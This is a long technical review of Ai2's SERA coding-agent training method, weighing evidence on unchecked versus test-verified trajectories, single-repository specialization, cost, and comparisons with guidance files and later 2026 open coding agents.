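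The comparison with tested data does not show that unchecked data would have done as well, because Shen and colleagues used only trajectories with full overlap in both experiments, to mimic datasets that contain working code. The argument for unchecked data therefore depends on two results. Full-overlap data is about as good as tested data with Claude as the teacher, and unchecked data is about as good as full-overlap data with GLM-4.5-Air. Each result leaves room for a difference of a few points, and the two differences could add up. Training on a random sample of the Claude Sonnet 4 trajectories, without the overlap filter, would have tested the claim directly.

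An experiment in *BugPilot* also supports the reasoning behind SERA more directly. Sonwane and colleagues tried GPT-5 as the teacher, and it fixed more of the bugs than Claude Sonnet 4. But a student trained on GPT-5's successful trajectories scored only 31.4%, compared with 49.9% for the student that learned from Claude. With GPT-4o as the teacher, the student scored 21.6%, below the 25.0% they measured for Qwen3-32B without training.

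All of these trajectories ended in patches that passed the tests. Sonwane and colleagues blame the lack of written explanation in GPT-5's trajectories. Claude wrote some text alongside most of its tool calls, whereas GPT-5 did so less than once per trajectory on average. Their account fits the 18-point drop that Shen and colleagues saw when they removed the reasoning from GLM-4.5-Air's trajectories. A correct patch is evidently not enough to make a trajectory good training data, although it may still improve a good one.

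### Wrong answers that still teach

In support of their claim, Shen and colleagues cite Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), who in *Shape of Thought* trained small models on step-by-step solutions with wrong final answers. The solutions came from Gemma-2-27B, a larger model from Google. The table shows the best score of one student, Gemma-2-2B, after training on different kinds of solution:

| Task | Correct solutions | Wrong solutions | Human-written solutions |
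|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 38% | 40% | 29% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 23% | 19% | 17% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 29% | 26% | 22% |
| Reaching a target number by arithmetic (Countdown) | 36% | 16% | – |

The student model learned more from a model's wrong solutions than from correct ones written by people. Chandra and colleagues attribute this to two things: text from a language model is closer to what the student would write itself, which makes it easier to learn from, and a solution with a wrong answer often contains many sound steps. They examined ten wrong solutions by Gemma-2-27B and found only minor problems in six. Of ten solutions with correct answers, four had fundamentally flawed reasoning.

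But when the same model wrote both kinds of solution, training on the correct ones gave better results in three of the four tasks. The gap was widest in Countdown, where one wrong step makes the answer wrong. Two other student models scored 38% and 34% on Countdown with correct solutions, compared with 21% and 18% with wrong ones. The study supports the claim that wrong data can be useful, but gives less support to the stronger claim that checking adds nothing.

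The amount of error also mattered. Chandra and colleagues had Gemma-2-27B write thoroughly wrong solutions to the MATH problems, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed them with correct ones. Gemma-2-2B scored 18% when a quarter of its training data was flawed in this way and 8% when all of it was, below the 12% it scored with no training and no examples.

SERA's trajectories are probably closer to the mildly wrong solutions, because the teacher is a capable agent that can run its code as it works. But the comparison is loose, because Chandra and colleagues trained models of at most 9 billion parameters to write short answers, while an agent's trajectory has many more steps that a model could learn from.

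### Evidence from agents in 2026

Several groups have since studied the same question with agents. Two of the most relevant studies are about terminal agents, which use a command line for many kinds of work, such as analysing data or setting up a server. The two studies reach opposite conclusions about whether to filter training data by outcome.

In *Terminal-World*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) generated 5,723 trajectories and tested every result, but kept the failures for training. An 8-billion-parameter student trained on all the trajectories solved 15.7% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 10.1% when trained only on the roughly 2,300 successes. Training on a reduced dataset of the same size gave 12.4%, so having less data does not fully explain the drop. Cheng and colleagues suggest that failed trajectories cover harder tasks and contain more attempts to recover from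 errors.

The comparison at equal size is very fragile because the benchmark has only 89 tasks, and the difference between 10.1% and 12.4% is two tasks. A student with 14 billion parameters showed a gap of the same size. The gap between training on the successes alone and training on the full dataset is larger, at five tasks, but much of it may come from the full dataset having more than twice as many examples. That is still a practical reason to keep failures, since a team that discards them has to pay for new trajectories to replace them.

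*Large-Scale Terminal Agentic Trajectory Generation from Dockerized Environments* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear benefit from checking trajectories by execution. One training set contained trajectories that passed a program written for each task to check whether the agent had produced the required result. The other contained trajectories that GPT-5.1 judged successful after reading them. At every size from 1,000 to 8,000 trajectories, the student model trained on the code-checked set did better, most clearly with 4,000 or fewer.

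Both sets were checked, so this compares a strict filter with a lenient one. The tasks were also very hard for the teacher. Wu and colleagues made up to four attempts at each task but got only about one verified trajectory for every 20 tasks. A lenient filter on such data probably lets through many attempts that achieved little. SERA's teacher chooses its own change to a working codebase, so it is less likely to fail completely.

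Approval by a language model can be a very weak check. In *SWE-CRITIX*, Hu and Chong (2026) asked Qwen3-30B-A3B to judge 43,445 coding trajectories with known test results. It recognised 51 of the 14,704 failures. Its accuracy was 57%, while calling every trajectory a success would have scored 66%. Special training raised its accuracy to 78%, but it still missed more than a third of the failures. GPT-5.1 is presumably a better judge than a model of this size without that training. SERA's pipeline relies on similar judgment when the teacher reviews its own first rollout.

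Some groups now filter trajectories by how the agent behaved, either in addition to the outcome or instead of it. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) uses a language model to remove trajectories in which the agent repeats a command in a loop, ignores error messages or gives up at the first problem. The filtering instructions in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) state that success or failure alone does not determine a trajectory's value for training. A survey, *Terminal Agents* (2026), adds that keeping only successful trajectories can remove the passages in which an agent diagnoses and repairs a mistake.

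*FailForge* (2026) describes another use for failures. An agent works out what went wrong in a failed attempt and writes guidance for a new one, and the pipeline removes the guidance before training. Student models with 4 billion parameters edited the right files more often when trained on this data than when trained on successes alone. The failures help here because the pipeline corrects them first, so the result does not support training on uncorrected failures.

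The choice of tasks can matter as much as checking that the trajectories are correct. *SWE-Master* compared two training sets of correct trajectories, one selected at random and one that left out tasks the teacher always or never solved. The second set raised the student's score from 54.2% to 57.8%. Any comparison of checked and unchecked data has to account for this effect, because filtering by tests also removes the hardest tasks, which the teacher rarely solves.

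A compromise is to keep doubtful trajectories but give them less weight. Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, gave full weight to repairs that the benchmark's tests confirmed and as little as a quarter of that to repairs with weaker evidence. They also favoured trajectories that explored more places in the code and took fewer steps. On 270 issues from SWE-bench Verified, the student scored 31.9% before training, 33.7% with equal weights and 35.2% with the full weighting scheme. The difference between the last two scores is about four issues, and part of it came from the preference for exploration. Reinforcement learning, which used test results in the reward, then raised the score to 43.0%.

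### When correctness may start to matter

Shen and colleagues expect their finding to have a limit. They find it conceptually surprising that verification makes so little difference, and suggest that once a model has learned the basic skills, it may need correct code to improve further. They could not test this at their scale.

The experiments by Zeng and colleagues come closer to that situation, because their student was already a capable coding agent. Qwen3.5-9B resolved 59.6% of SWE-bench Verified before any further training, which is more than SERA-32B resolves after its training. Zeng and colleagues collected 16,000 trajectories and trained the student on different selections from them. They also used SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, and SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks.

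| Training data | Verified | Multilingual | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6% | 41.3% | 32.3% |
| All 16,000, unchecked | 58.8% | 41.3% | 31.9% |
| 4,000 chosen at random | 58.2% | 44.3% | 32.0% |
| 4,000 ranked highest by their checker | 60.6% | 47.7% | 35.3% |

Unchecked data barely improved results, even in large amounts. The two selections of 4,000 give the fairest comparison, since they came from the same collection and differed only in how Zeng and colleagues chose them. The checked selection did better by 2.4, 3.4 and 3.3 points. Each gap is close to the size that Shen and colleagues tell readers to distrust, but all three are in favor of the checked selection.

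SERA's teacher always had a working installation of the project, but Zeng and colleagues' agents worked in a plain Linux system without the projects installed, so they often could not run the code they were editing. This may have made the unchecked trajectories worse. The checker may also have favoured easier tasks, as test filters do.

Even with these reservations, the results fit Shen and colleagues' explanation. Qwen3-32B could learn a lot from any competent trajectory, while Qwen3.5-9B already had most of the basic skills. A team that applies SERA's recipe to a newer base model should therefore run a small comparison of checked and unchecked data before paying for a large unchecked dataset.

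## Adapting SERA to a single repository

An agent's average score on 12 public projects matters little to a company with one codebase. In its case for SERA, Ai2 points out that closed agents lack knowledge of such a company's internal functions, conventions and tools. Ai2 proposes repository specialization, which means fine-tuning a model on trajectories from the one codebase it will work on.

Shen and colleagues reason that a student trained on thousands of trajectories from one codebase can outperform a larger teacher because it starts each task with some knowledge of that codebase in its weights. A teacher such as GLM-4.5-Air has to work out an unfamiliar codebase afresh in every task, and everything it reads has to fit into its context. The average SWE-bench codebase has 438,000 lines. At roughly ten tokens a line, that is more than 130 times what a 32K context can hold.

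Suppose a user of the invented job-scheduling library reports that it misreads "1h30m". An agent new to the library has to search for the code that handles durations, open a file or two and find out how the library reports errors. The output from all these steps stays in its history. A specialized student might go straight to `parse_duration`, because the teacher visited that function many times in the training data.

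The student does not train on the contents of the repository's files, so it learns about the repository indirectly. It learns file paths from the teacher's commands, function names from the teacher's searches, explanations from its reasoning, and local style from its edits.

Shen and colleagues give two further reasons to specialize. Some companies in healthcare, finance and defence cannot let their code leave a secure environment. Companies willing to share their code would still wait many months for a frontier model trained on it. Some providers let customers fine-tune a closed model by training a small set of additional weights, but Shen and colleagues dismiss this as often too impractical or costly for large deployments.

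Shen and colleagues conclude from this that any team can cheaply build a small model that "outperforms frontier systems on their own codebase". Their experiments do not test that claim, because they compared the specialized models with GLM-4.5-Air and Devstral-Small-2, neither of which was a frontier system.

### Student against teacher on Django, Sympy and Sphinx

To measure specialization, Shen and colleagues needed codebases with known issues and tests. They chose Django, Sympy and Sphinx, which supply 350 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. Each project's issues span several years, so they generated trajectories from five versions of its code, evenly spaced in time from the earliest to the latest in the benchmark.

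They then trained a separate copy of Qwen3-32B for each project on 8,000 trajectories: 3,000 from second rollouts, with a line-level recall of at least 0.5, and 5,000 from first rollouts. They used both kinds because most of the trajectories were longer than 32K tokens, which left too few of either kind to use alone. They chose the proportions based on preliminary experiments and left finding the best mixture to future work.

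The table shows resolve rates at 32K context, averaged over three runs:

| Project | Specialized student | Teacher (GLM-4.5-Air) | Devstral-Small-2 | Student compared with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Django | 52.2% ± 1.6 | 51.2% ± 1.8 | 51.3% ± 1.7 | about 2 more issues |
| Sympy | 51.1% ± 1.5 | 48.9% ± 3.1 | 47.6% ± 4.7 | about 2 more issues |
| Sphinx | 37.1% ± 7.0 | 43.5% ± 0.6 | 39.0% ± 4.2 | about 3 fewer issues |

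Across all 350 issues, the students solved about 175 and the teacher about 174. These results only partly support the abstract's phrase "matches or exceeds teacher model performance." The students roughly matched the teacher overall, but leads of two issues are too small to show that they exceeded it. Shen and colleagues list this among their low-confidence results because the error bars overlap.

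Matching a much larger teacher would still be useful. SERA-32B-GA, trained on 16,000 general trajectories from the same teacher, scored about four points below that teacher on the full benchmark.

### How the choice of filter helped the students

The scores in that table depend on how the group selected the first-rollout trajectories. It wanted to remove those in which the teacher edited too much or filled its context with long outputs. One filter dropped every trajectory with a patch of more than 40 lines. A second dropped those whose tool results averaged more than 600 tokens. Shen and colleagues trained students without filters, with the first filter and with both:

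| Project | No filter | Short patches | Short patches and tool results | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Django | 49.9% ± 1.6 | 52.2% ± 1.6 | 50.1% ± 3.0 | 51.2% |
| Sympy | 46.7% ± 2.7 | 51.1% ± 1.5 | 44.9% ± 1.5 | 48.9% |
| Sphinx | 32.3% ± 1.9 | 30.3% ± 7.0 | 37.1% ± 7.0 | 43.5% |

The comparison with the teacher uses the best student in each row. The group measured all these students on the same issues that it used for the comparison, which gives the students an unfair advantage. Even if the filters had no effect on Django, the three averages would differ by chance. With a standard deviation of 1.64 points between runs, the best of three such averages would be too high by about

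0.85 × 1.64 / √3 ≈ 0.8 points,

where 0.85 is the expected maximum of three random draws from a standard normal distribution. The Django student's lead over the teacher is 1.0 points.

Without filters, all three students trail the teacher, by 1.3 points on Django, 2.2 on Sympy and 11.2 on Sphinx, or nine or ten issues in total. No single setting matches the teacher on all three repositories. The short-patch filter that worked best for Django and Sympy would have left the Sphinx student 13 points behind.

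The filters made almost no difference when applied to general training data. On the full benchmark, student models trained on general first-rollout trajectories scored 43.9% without a filter, 43.7% with only short patches and 44.0% with only short tool results. Some of the benefit on single projects may therefore be noise, since each project has fewer issues and its scores vary more.

Shen and colleagues think the effect depends on the codebase and advise users to develop their own filters. To do that properly, a team needs two sets of issues that come with tests, one for choosing the filter and another for measuring the result. Django has enough issues for such a split, but the paper does not report one.

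### A longer context favours the teacher

At 64K context, all three students trail the teacher even with the best filters:

| Project | Specialized student | Teacher (GLM-4.5-Air) | Devstral-Small-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Django | 56.6% ± 0.7 | 58.6% ± 1.4 | 62.6% ± 1.3 |
| Sympy | 48.0% ± 4.6 | 56.0% ± 1.3 | 56.2% ± 3.3 |
| Sphinx | 35.6% ± 1.3 | 48.9% ± 2.0 | 53.8% ± 4.7 |

The students solve 16 or 17 fewer issues than the teacher in total. Only the Django student scored higher with a context longer than 32K. The other two scored slightly lower than at 32K, though both drops are within the noise.

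Shen and colleagues attribute the result to the 32K limit on the training examples, as they do for SERA-32B. The result also fits their argument that knowledge in the weights makes up for a short context, because the student's advantage should then shrink once the teacher can read more of the codebase. Training students on longer trajectories would help to distinguish these explanations.

The specialized student was no more accurate than GLM-4.5-Air with a 64K context on any of the three projects. A team that can run GLM-4.5-Air this way would still save hardware by using the student, which needs only one GPU.

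### Django data against general data

The experiments give better evidence on a different question, whether data from the target codebase is worth more than data from elsewhere. The table adds a student trained on 10,000 general first-rollout trajectories, and one trained on Django and Sympy together:

| Training data | Django | Sympy |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 trajectories from the project, best filter | 52.2% | 51.1% |
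| 8,000 trajectories from the project, no filter | 49.9% | 46.7% |
| 4,000 from Django and 4,000 from Sympy | 50.1% | 46.2% |
| 10,000 general trajectories | 45.6% | 48.9% |

On Django, the specialized student beat the general one by 6.6 points, or about 15 issues, with fewer training examples. The unfiltered Django student was still 4.3 points ahead, so the advantage does not depend on the filter.

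The evidence for specialization on Sympy is weak. The best specialized student scored only 2.2 points higher than the general student, a difference of fewer than two issues, and the unfiltered student scored 2.2 points lower than the general student. The general student scored 48.9%, the same as the teacher. The paper gives no such comparison for Sphinx.

Training on both projects at once gave an average of 48.2%, compared with 47.3% for general data. Shen and colleagues take this as a sign that one model can specialize in several codebases, which would suit a company with more than one. But the whole gain came from Django, and on Sympy the student trained on both did worse than the general one.

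The group trained more students on mixtures of Django and general data to see how the proportion of specialized data affects scores. The specialization ratio α is the share of the training set that comes from Django, so a set of 8,000 trajectories with α = 0.25 has 2,000 from Django and 6,000 from the general collection. The group tested ratios of 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1 with growing amounts of data and fitted a curve to the scores for each ratio.

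With α = 1, the student reached the teacher's 51.2% on Django at about 8,000 trajectories, while with α = 0 it had not reached that score at 16,000. Mixtures with more Django data had higher fitted ceilings, but these ceilings lie beyond the measured range and are as uncertain as those in the cost estimates.

The ratio of Django to general data already had a clear effect at 1,500 trajectories. Shen and colleagues compared the four ratios with an analysis of variance, which tests whether groups differ by more than the variation within them would explain (F(3, 8) = 10.78, p = .003). Pure Django data beat general data (p = .009), and so did the mixture with 75% Django data (p = .005).

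The mixture's lower p-value implies that it scored at least as well as pure Django data at this size, since all groups had the same number of runs. A team that is short of its own trajectories could try filling a quarter of its training set with Ai2's free general data. It would need to check the result, because the mixture experiment covered only Django.

### Training on later versions of the code

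Some of Django's advantage may come from how the group chose the five Django versions. The group generated the training data without using the benchmark's issues, but a later version of Django normally includes the developers' fixes for earlier issues.

If developers fixed a bug in `parse_duration` in the second year of a five-year period, the pipeline might pick the function from the fourth-year version. The teacher would then read the corrected code and perhaps quote it in its reasoning. The student would be trained on that trajectory and later be given the original issue with the old, broken code.

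The effect may be small, because both models had probably seen recent Django code already. But a team working on its own software can't train on fixes that haven't been written yet. A stricter experiment would generate data only from versions older than the test issues and use the general student, trained without these Django trajectories, as a baseline.

### No test on private code

Ai2 recommends specialization for private code but tested it only on public projects, which Shen and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. They had no issues from private repositories to measure the result, and Django, Sympy and Sphinx were probably in the base model's original training data.

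This could bias the results in either direction. Specialization could help more on private code, because Qwen3-32B may have had less to learn about Django than about an unfamiliar codebase. But GLM-4.5-Air had probably been trained on Django too, which would have helped it produce good trajectories. If a teacher model misinterprets an internal function in private code, its trajectories could train the student to make the same mistake, and the pipeline runs no tests that might expose it.

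Dettmers argues that the student can surpass the teacher because the training data comes from private repositories "that the teacher has never seen". None of the published experiments used such data. Shen and colleagues are more cautious and expect any advantage over the teacher to be modest and to level off, at which point a stronger teacher would be a better investment than more data.

### Applying the method to a team's own codebase

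A team that wants to try it can use Ai2's published code, which supports only Python projects. According to the instructions by Shen and colleagues, the work goes roughly like this:

1. Copy the repository to a mirror on GitHub, which the pipeline requires. Ai2 provides a shared mirror, but everyone can see the code there, so a team with private code must set up its own private one.
2. List the project in a settings file, with its installation commands, Python version and main source folder. The team can name the versions it wants. Otherwise, the pipeline picks five from the past 365 days.
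3. Let the pipeline build a Docker container for each version, an isolated system with the project installed. The team can store the containers online to avoid rebuilding them, but they contain the code and so must also stay private.
4. Download old issues from the project with a script that Ai2 supplies, to use as samples for the task descriptions.
5. Start the teacher and generate the two rollouts for each function. By default, the pipeline looks for full overlap between the patches, so a team that wants Ai2's setting must lower the threshold to 0.5.
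6. Fine-tune the student on the trajectories and connect it to Claude Code through Ai2's proxy.

The teacher model also processes the code, so it has to run on hardware the team trusts. Two H100 GPUs are enough to run GLM-4.5-Air if the team quantizes the model's weights. Paying Z.ai or Anthropic to run the teacher is easier, but it sends them the code the team wanted to protect.

Generating 8,000 trajectories would take eight GPUs just under three days at the rate Dettmers reports. The $1,300 Ai2 quotes for specialization appears to exclude the cost of generating trajectories that are too long to use, which were the majority for Django, Sympy and Sphinx. If half of a team's trajectories are too long, replacing them adds about $1,000.

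Small codebases may also need several passes. One pass through 1,000 functions in five versions of the code gives up to 10,000 trajectories. Perhaps fewer than 5,000 of these fit within 32K tokens. The team can go through the functions again with other bug types, or include slightly truncated trajectories.

None of these steps measures whether the student has become better at its work. To measure that, the team needs tasks with tests from its own project, which are laborious to build. Kozyrev, Kozyrev and Podkopaev (2026), in *Skill Issue*, tried to build them for three projects written in Kotlin. They undid old changes in a current version of the code, ran the tests and kept a change as a task if some tests then failed. For koog, a JetBrains project, 660 accepted pull requests yielded 119 usable tasks. On a test set of that size, a gain as large as the one on Django would be about eight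 tasks.

### When the code keeps changing

A specialized student is trained on the codebase as it was when the teacher worked on it, so it becomes outdated as developers change the code. Shen and colleagues suggest that teams retrain as their code evolves. At $1,300 each time, monthly retraining would cost $15,600 a year. A team could presumably generate new data only for the functions that have changed, but the SERA paper does not test this.

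Outdated knowledge doesn't always do much harm. An agent reads the current files before it edits them, so being wrong about where a function is located may only lead to a failed search. Being wrong about how an internal function behaves is more dangerous, because the agent may not check.

Kozyrev and colleagues had this problem with written instructions for an agent. In their first setup, each task used the version of the code it came from, so the tasks spanned months of the project's history. The resulting instructions described modules and functions that no longer existed, and the agent failed tasks by following them. Building every task on one current version fixed the problem.

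By default, SERA uses five versions of the repository from the past year, which carries a similar risk. Older versions made sense in the Django experiment because the test issues were equally old. A team that only works on the current code may do better with recent versions, which it can specify in the settings file.

### Retrieval and fine-tuning at IBM

Fine-tuning is one way to give a model knowledge of a codebase. Another is retrieval, in which a search program finds relevant code and adds it to the prompt. Retrieval leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the team only has to keep the collection of code up to date.

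*Automated Customization of LLMs for Enterprise Code Repositories Using Semantic Scopes* (Finkler, Janssen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on private code at IBM. One codebase was a database system with 13 million lines of C and C++, and the other was a platform for managing buildings and equipment with 1.3 million lines of Java. The task was code completion, in which a developer presses a key and the model fills in the current piece of code, such as the arguments of a function call, without any instructions.

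The group split each codebase into pairs, each containing a stretch of code and the piece that follows it. The database system yielded 200,000 pairs. For retrieval, a program found the three or five pairs most similar to the code at hand and gave the model their endings. For fine-tuning, the model was trained on the same pairs. The group scored the model's output by the number of single-character changes needed to turn it into the developers' code, so lower is better.

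The table gives averages for IBM's 8-billion-parameter Granite model on the database system. It counts only the opening part of each output that came closest to the correct code:

| Code to complete | No adaptation | Retrieval | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging call | 347 | 170 | 129 |
| Function call | 84 | 82 | 42 |
| Function body | 404 | 338 | 321 |
| Loop body | 284 | 301 | 238 |
| Body of an if-branch | 188 | 194 | 229 |
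| Body of an else-branch | 186 | 171 | 189 |

Fine-tuning helped most with function calls and logging, where the project has its own firm conventions. It did not help with if- and else-branches, which vary more. In one example, gpt-oss-120b was given the start of the file and a prompt written for the task, but filled in only three of a logging call's required arguments correctly. The fine-tuned Granite model supplied usable values for all of them in about a second.

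Measured over the whole output, the gap was far larger, with 144 changes for logging calls after fine-tuning and 10,188 with retrieval. Most of this gap arose because the unadapted model kept writing after it had completed the call, even with retrieval. Developers who tried the fine-tuned model liked its short suggestions, but their brevity doesn't show that the model learned the codebase.

These results support the basic idea behind repository specialization, because the models learned conventions from private code. They are weaker evidence about agents, because the search program chose its examples in one step, using a small general-purpose text model, whereas an agent can search repeatedly and read whole files. Finkler and colleagues leave agents to future work. The training data was also the developers' own code, so no teacher model could introduce misunderstandings.

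They found that small changes in the training settings caused unexpectedly large differences in quality, which they traced mainly to numerical instability. They also found that when they trained on parts of the files that the test cases came from, the scores looked better than developers' experience with new code. Shen and colleagues did not hold any files out of training. This is reasonable for an agent that maintains existing code, but the SERA results may not carry over to newly written parts of a project.

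### Written guidance for the agent

A cheaper option is a text file with advice about the project, which the scaffold shows to the agent at the start of each task. Many developers already keep one, often named AGENTS.md. It might explain how to run the tests or which module handles logins.

Evidence on such files is mixed. Lulla and colleagues (2026) found that they cut an agent's running time by 28.6%, while Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) found that files written by a language model lowered resolve rates by about 3%. Shepard and Albrecht (2026) reviewed both studies in *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* and suspected that a file's effect depends on how it is written.

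Their own method improves a guidance file by trial and error. A language model writes ten bug-fixing tasks for the project, attempts each one with the current guidance, evaluates the attempts and proposes changes to the file. The cycle repeats three to five times, and the file never exceeds 3,000 characters. For Django, the process replaced vague advice such as "Run the smallest relevant test first" with instructions that name specific test files and modules.

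Shepard and Albrecht tested the files with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight model of about SERA-32B's size, in four runs on SWE-bench Verified:

| Guidance | All 500 issues | Django |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| Summary of the code's structure and general advice | 28.3% | 31.2% |
| Refined by trial and error | 33.0% | 35.3% |

The gain on Django was 7.6 points, slightly more than the 6.6 points that separate SERA's Django student from its general one. Tuning a file takes at most about 110 calls to the model, with around 8,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output each. At the API prices for GLM-4.5-Air, that would cost

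110 × (8,000 × $0.20 + 2,000 × $1.10) / 1,000,000 ≈ $0.42.

The two gains are not directly comparable, because this agent started from a much lower score and had only 16K tokens of context. Guidance mainly helped it produce patches that the benchmark could test, which it did for 56% of issues, up from 42%. The share of those patches that resolved the issue stayed near 59%. Almost half of the added lines described general working habits, such as reproducing a bug before fixing it, and only 30% concerned the project's structure. A SERA student already learns such habits from its teacher, so it might gain less from the file.

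Stronger agents seem to gain less, or at least less clearly. Kozyrev and colleagues used two automatic methods to write guidance files for Claude Code with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, which resolved about 53% of their tasks unaided. Files from the better method raised the agent's score by an average of 4.9 points over runs without a file. With only 20 to 26 test tasks per project, they could not distinguish this gain from the agent's normal variation. Each attempt at a task cost $0.84, and producing one file cost between $182 and $485, not far from the price of a small SERA training run.

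One of koog's maintainers read the files and found knowledge in them that people normally gain only by working on the project, along with general advice the agent did not need. On two open issues, the agent finished in less than half the time with either file. Developers can also read, correct and review a file like any other change to the code, which they can't do with a student's weights.

*Learning to Commit* is closer to the case Ai2 has in mind, because it used an internal codebase. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 attempt 24 past changes, compare each attempt with what the developers did, and record the lessons in a document. They then tested the agent only on later changes, which avoids the problem with Django's later versions. In the best of four setups, the overlap between the files the agent edited and those the developers edited rose from 61% to 80%, and the agent's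 patches contained less unnecessary code. The overlap did not improve in the weakest setup, and the study had only seven test tasks.

None of these studies compared written guidance with a specialized agent on the same codebase. A team can also use both, since a fine-tuned model can read a guidance file like any other. A team with a small set of test tasks could start with the file and then measure how much fine-tuning adds.

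## Coding agents released after SERA, February to December 2026

Ai2 chose imitation over reinforcement learning mainly because it was cheaper and easier to run. Results from later open agents suggest that the better method depends on the base model. Teams that started from Qwen 3, as Ai2 did, improved it a great deal by training it to imitate a teacher model. The best results with Qwen 3.5, which Alibaba released a few weeks after SERA, came from reinforcement learning.

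### OpenThoughts-Agent: imitation with broader data

*OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenThinkerAgent-32B, the agent most like SERA-32B. It is Qwen3-32B fine-tuned on 100,000 trajectories, without reinforcement learning. The team, which included Ethan Shen, who led the work on SERA, released it in June with its data and code.

The group chose its training data by experiment. For each option, it generated 10,000 trajectories, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on them and tested the resulting model on two sets of terminal tasks and 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified. Each training run took 160 GPU-hours, and the group ran more than 100 experiments.

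The source of the tasks mattered most. Among 95 sources, SWE-smith gave the best overall result, with 32% of the SWE-bench issues resolved, while the worst source gave 0%. Stack Exchange questions about everyday computer problems helped more with terminal tasks, and a mixture of the four best sources worked well on both SWE-bench and terminal tasks. Having a language model rewrite the tasks did not reliably improve results at this scale, but choosing tasks on which GPT-5 wrote long answers added about three points on average.

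GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest on the benchmarks of the five candidate teachers, but its student was the worst, resolving 22% of the SWE-bench issues, compared with 28% for GLM-4.7's student and 33% for Kimi K2.5's. Sonwane and colleagues had found the same problem with GPT-5. Raoof and colleagues chose GLM-4.7 because its student had the best combined score.

The final pipeline discards trajectories with fewer than five turns but does not check whether the agent solved the task. The result is a second strong agent trained on largely unchecked data. The group did not compare its data with a test-verified set, so the result does not rule out a benefit from checking.

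The group also studied how much a student model learns from repeated work on the same material, which Ai2 had left open. Making more rollouts of the same tasks stopped helping at about 32,000 trajectories. The group then took the source with the fewest tasks, 997 questions about the Tezos cryptocurrency, and had a language model rewrite them into more than 21,000 variants. With these variants, the score on the 100 SWE-bench issues rose by 7.7 points between 32,000 and 100,000 trajectories. This result is encouraging for SERA's method, which draws a new bug type each time it returns to a function.

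The table compares the two agents with their shared base model, using the better of two scaffolds for each score:

| Benchmark | Qwen3-32B | SERA-32B | OpenThinkerAgent-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 29.1% | 49.4% | 54.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.5% | 9.7% | 26.2% |
| Aider Polyglot (code editing in six languages) | 28.9% | 26.7% | 32.4% |
| BFCL-Parity (calling functions) | 68.3% | 69.1% | 85.9% |
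| MedAgentBench (medical records) | 6.8% | 15.6% | 47.8% |
| GAIA-127 (general assistance) | 9.7% | 8.7% | 23.6% |
| FinanceAgent-Terminal | 9.3% | 17.3% | 44.0% |

SERA's training raised the SWE-bench score by 20 points but helped little with most other work, as one would expect from trajectories made only in Python repositories. OpenThinkerAgent's main advantage is its breadth. It leads SERA by 4.6 points on SWE-bench Verified, but it was trained on four times as many trajectories. In Ai2's cost experiments, each doubling of the data added about 2.5 points, so two doublings would have added about five.

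### Reuse of SERA, and no successor

Raoof and colleagues also trained models on SERA's data and report that their own data did better at every size. They write that SERA's dataset has at most 47,000 examples, but Ai2 published about 212,000 general trajectories, so the comparison seems to cover only part of SERA's data.

No other group appears to have released an agent trained on SERA's data or with Soft Verified Generation. Ai2 does not appear to have released a successor in the Open Coding Agents series either, and its *Newsletter archive* lists no later coding agent up to April 2026.

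### Imitation with the tests put back

Other teams also trained agents to imitate a teacher model but, unlike Ai2, used tests to filter the training data. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* describes an agent that scored 64.0% after training on 71,000 trajectories from DeepSeek-V3.2, all with patches that passed every unit test. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) describes the same filter for a much smaller model. It also combines trajectories from several agents with different tools to make the student less dependent on one scaffold. Such dependence was a weakness of SERA.

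Setting up the tests has become easier because agents can now do much of it. In *SWE-TRACE* (2026), an agent installs projects, fixes missing dependencies and checks that the tests run, starting from more than 1,000 repositories. Ai2's group had given up tests because it had nobody to build such a system.

*From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) first trains a model on trajectories made without running any code, whereas SERA's teacher could at least run its own scripts. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an old base model, reached 57.5% on SWE-bench Verified this way, and further training on trajectories with code execution raised its score to 62.2%. Both stages use imitation, with a context length of up to 128K tokens in training, so the scores are not directly comparable with SERA-32B's 54.2% at 64K.

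### Qwen 3.5 changes the starting point

*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) gives scores for several Qwen models in one scaffold, which makes it possible to see how much the base models improved:

| Model, without further training | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 51.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 76.2% |

Alibaba's newer models scored 23 points higher than its earlier coding model of similar size. SERA's training had added 25 points to Qwen3-32B's score at 32K context. By February 2026, a team could therefore get a better agent than SERA-32B by downloading a new model, without training it.

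It also became harder to improve a model by imitation. *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a project of Ai2 and the University of Washington, fine-tuned models on existing sets of terminal trajectories. This raised the score of Qwen 3 8B by as much as nine points but lowered that of Qwen 3.5 by as much as ten. The paper suggests that Qwen 3.5 was already too good to benefit. Zeng and colleagues similarly found that training on unchecked coding trajectories did not improve Qwen3.5-9B.

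Reinforcement learning still improved some models. Ivison and colleagues used it to train Qwen3.5-9B on 13,565 synthetic terminal tasks. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 46.2% to 55.3%, although the tasks did not imitate that benchmark, and its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 also rose by nine points. The stronger Qwen3.6-27B's score on Terminal-Bench rose only from 43.6% to 43.9%.

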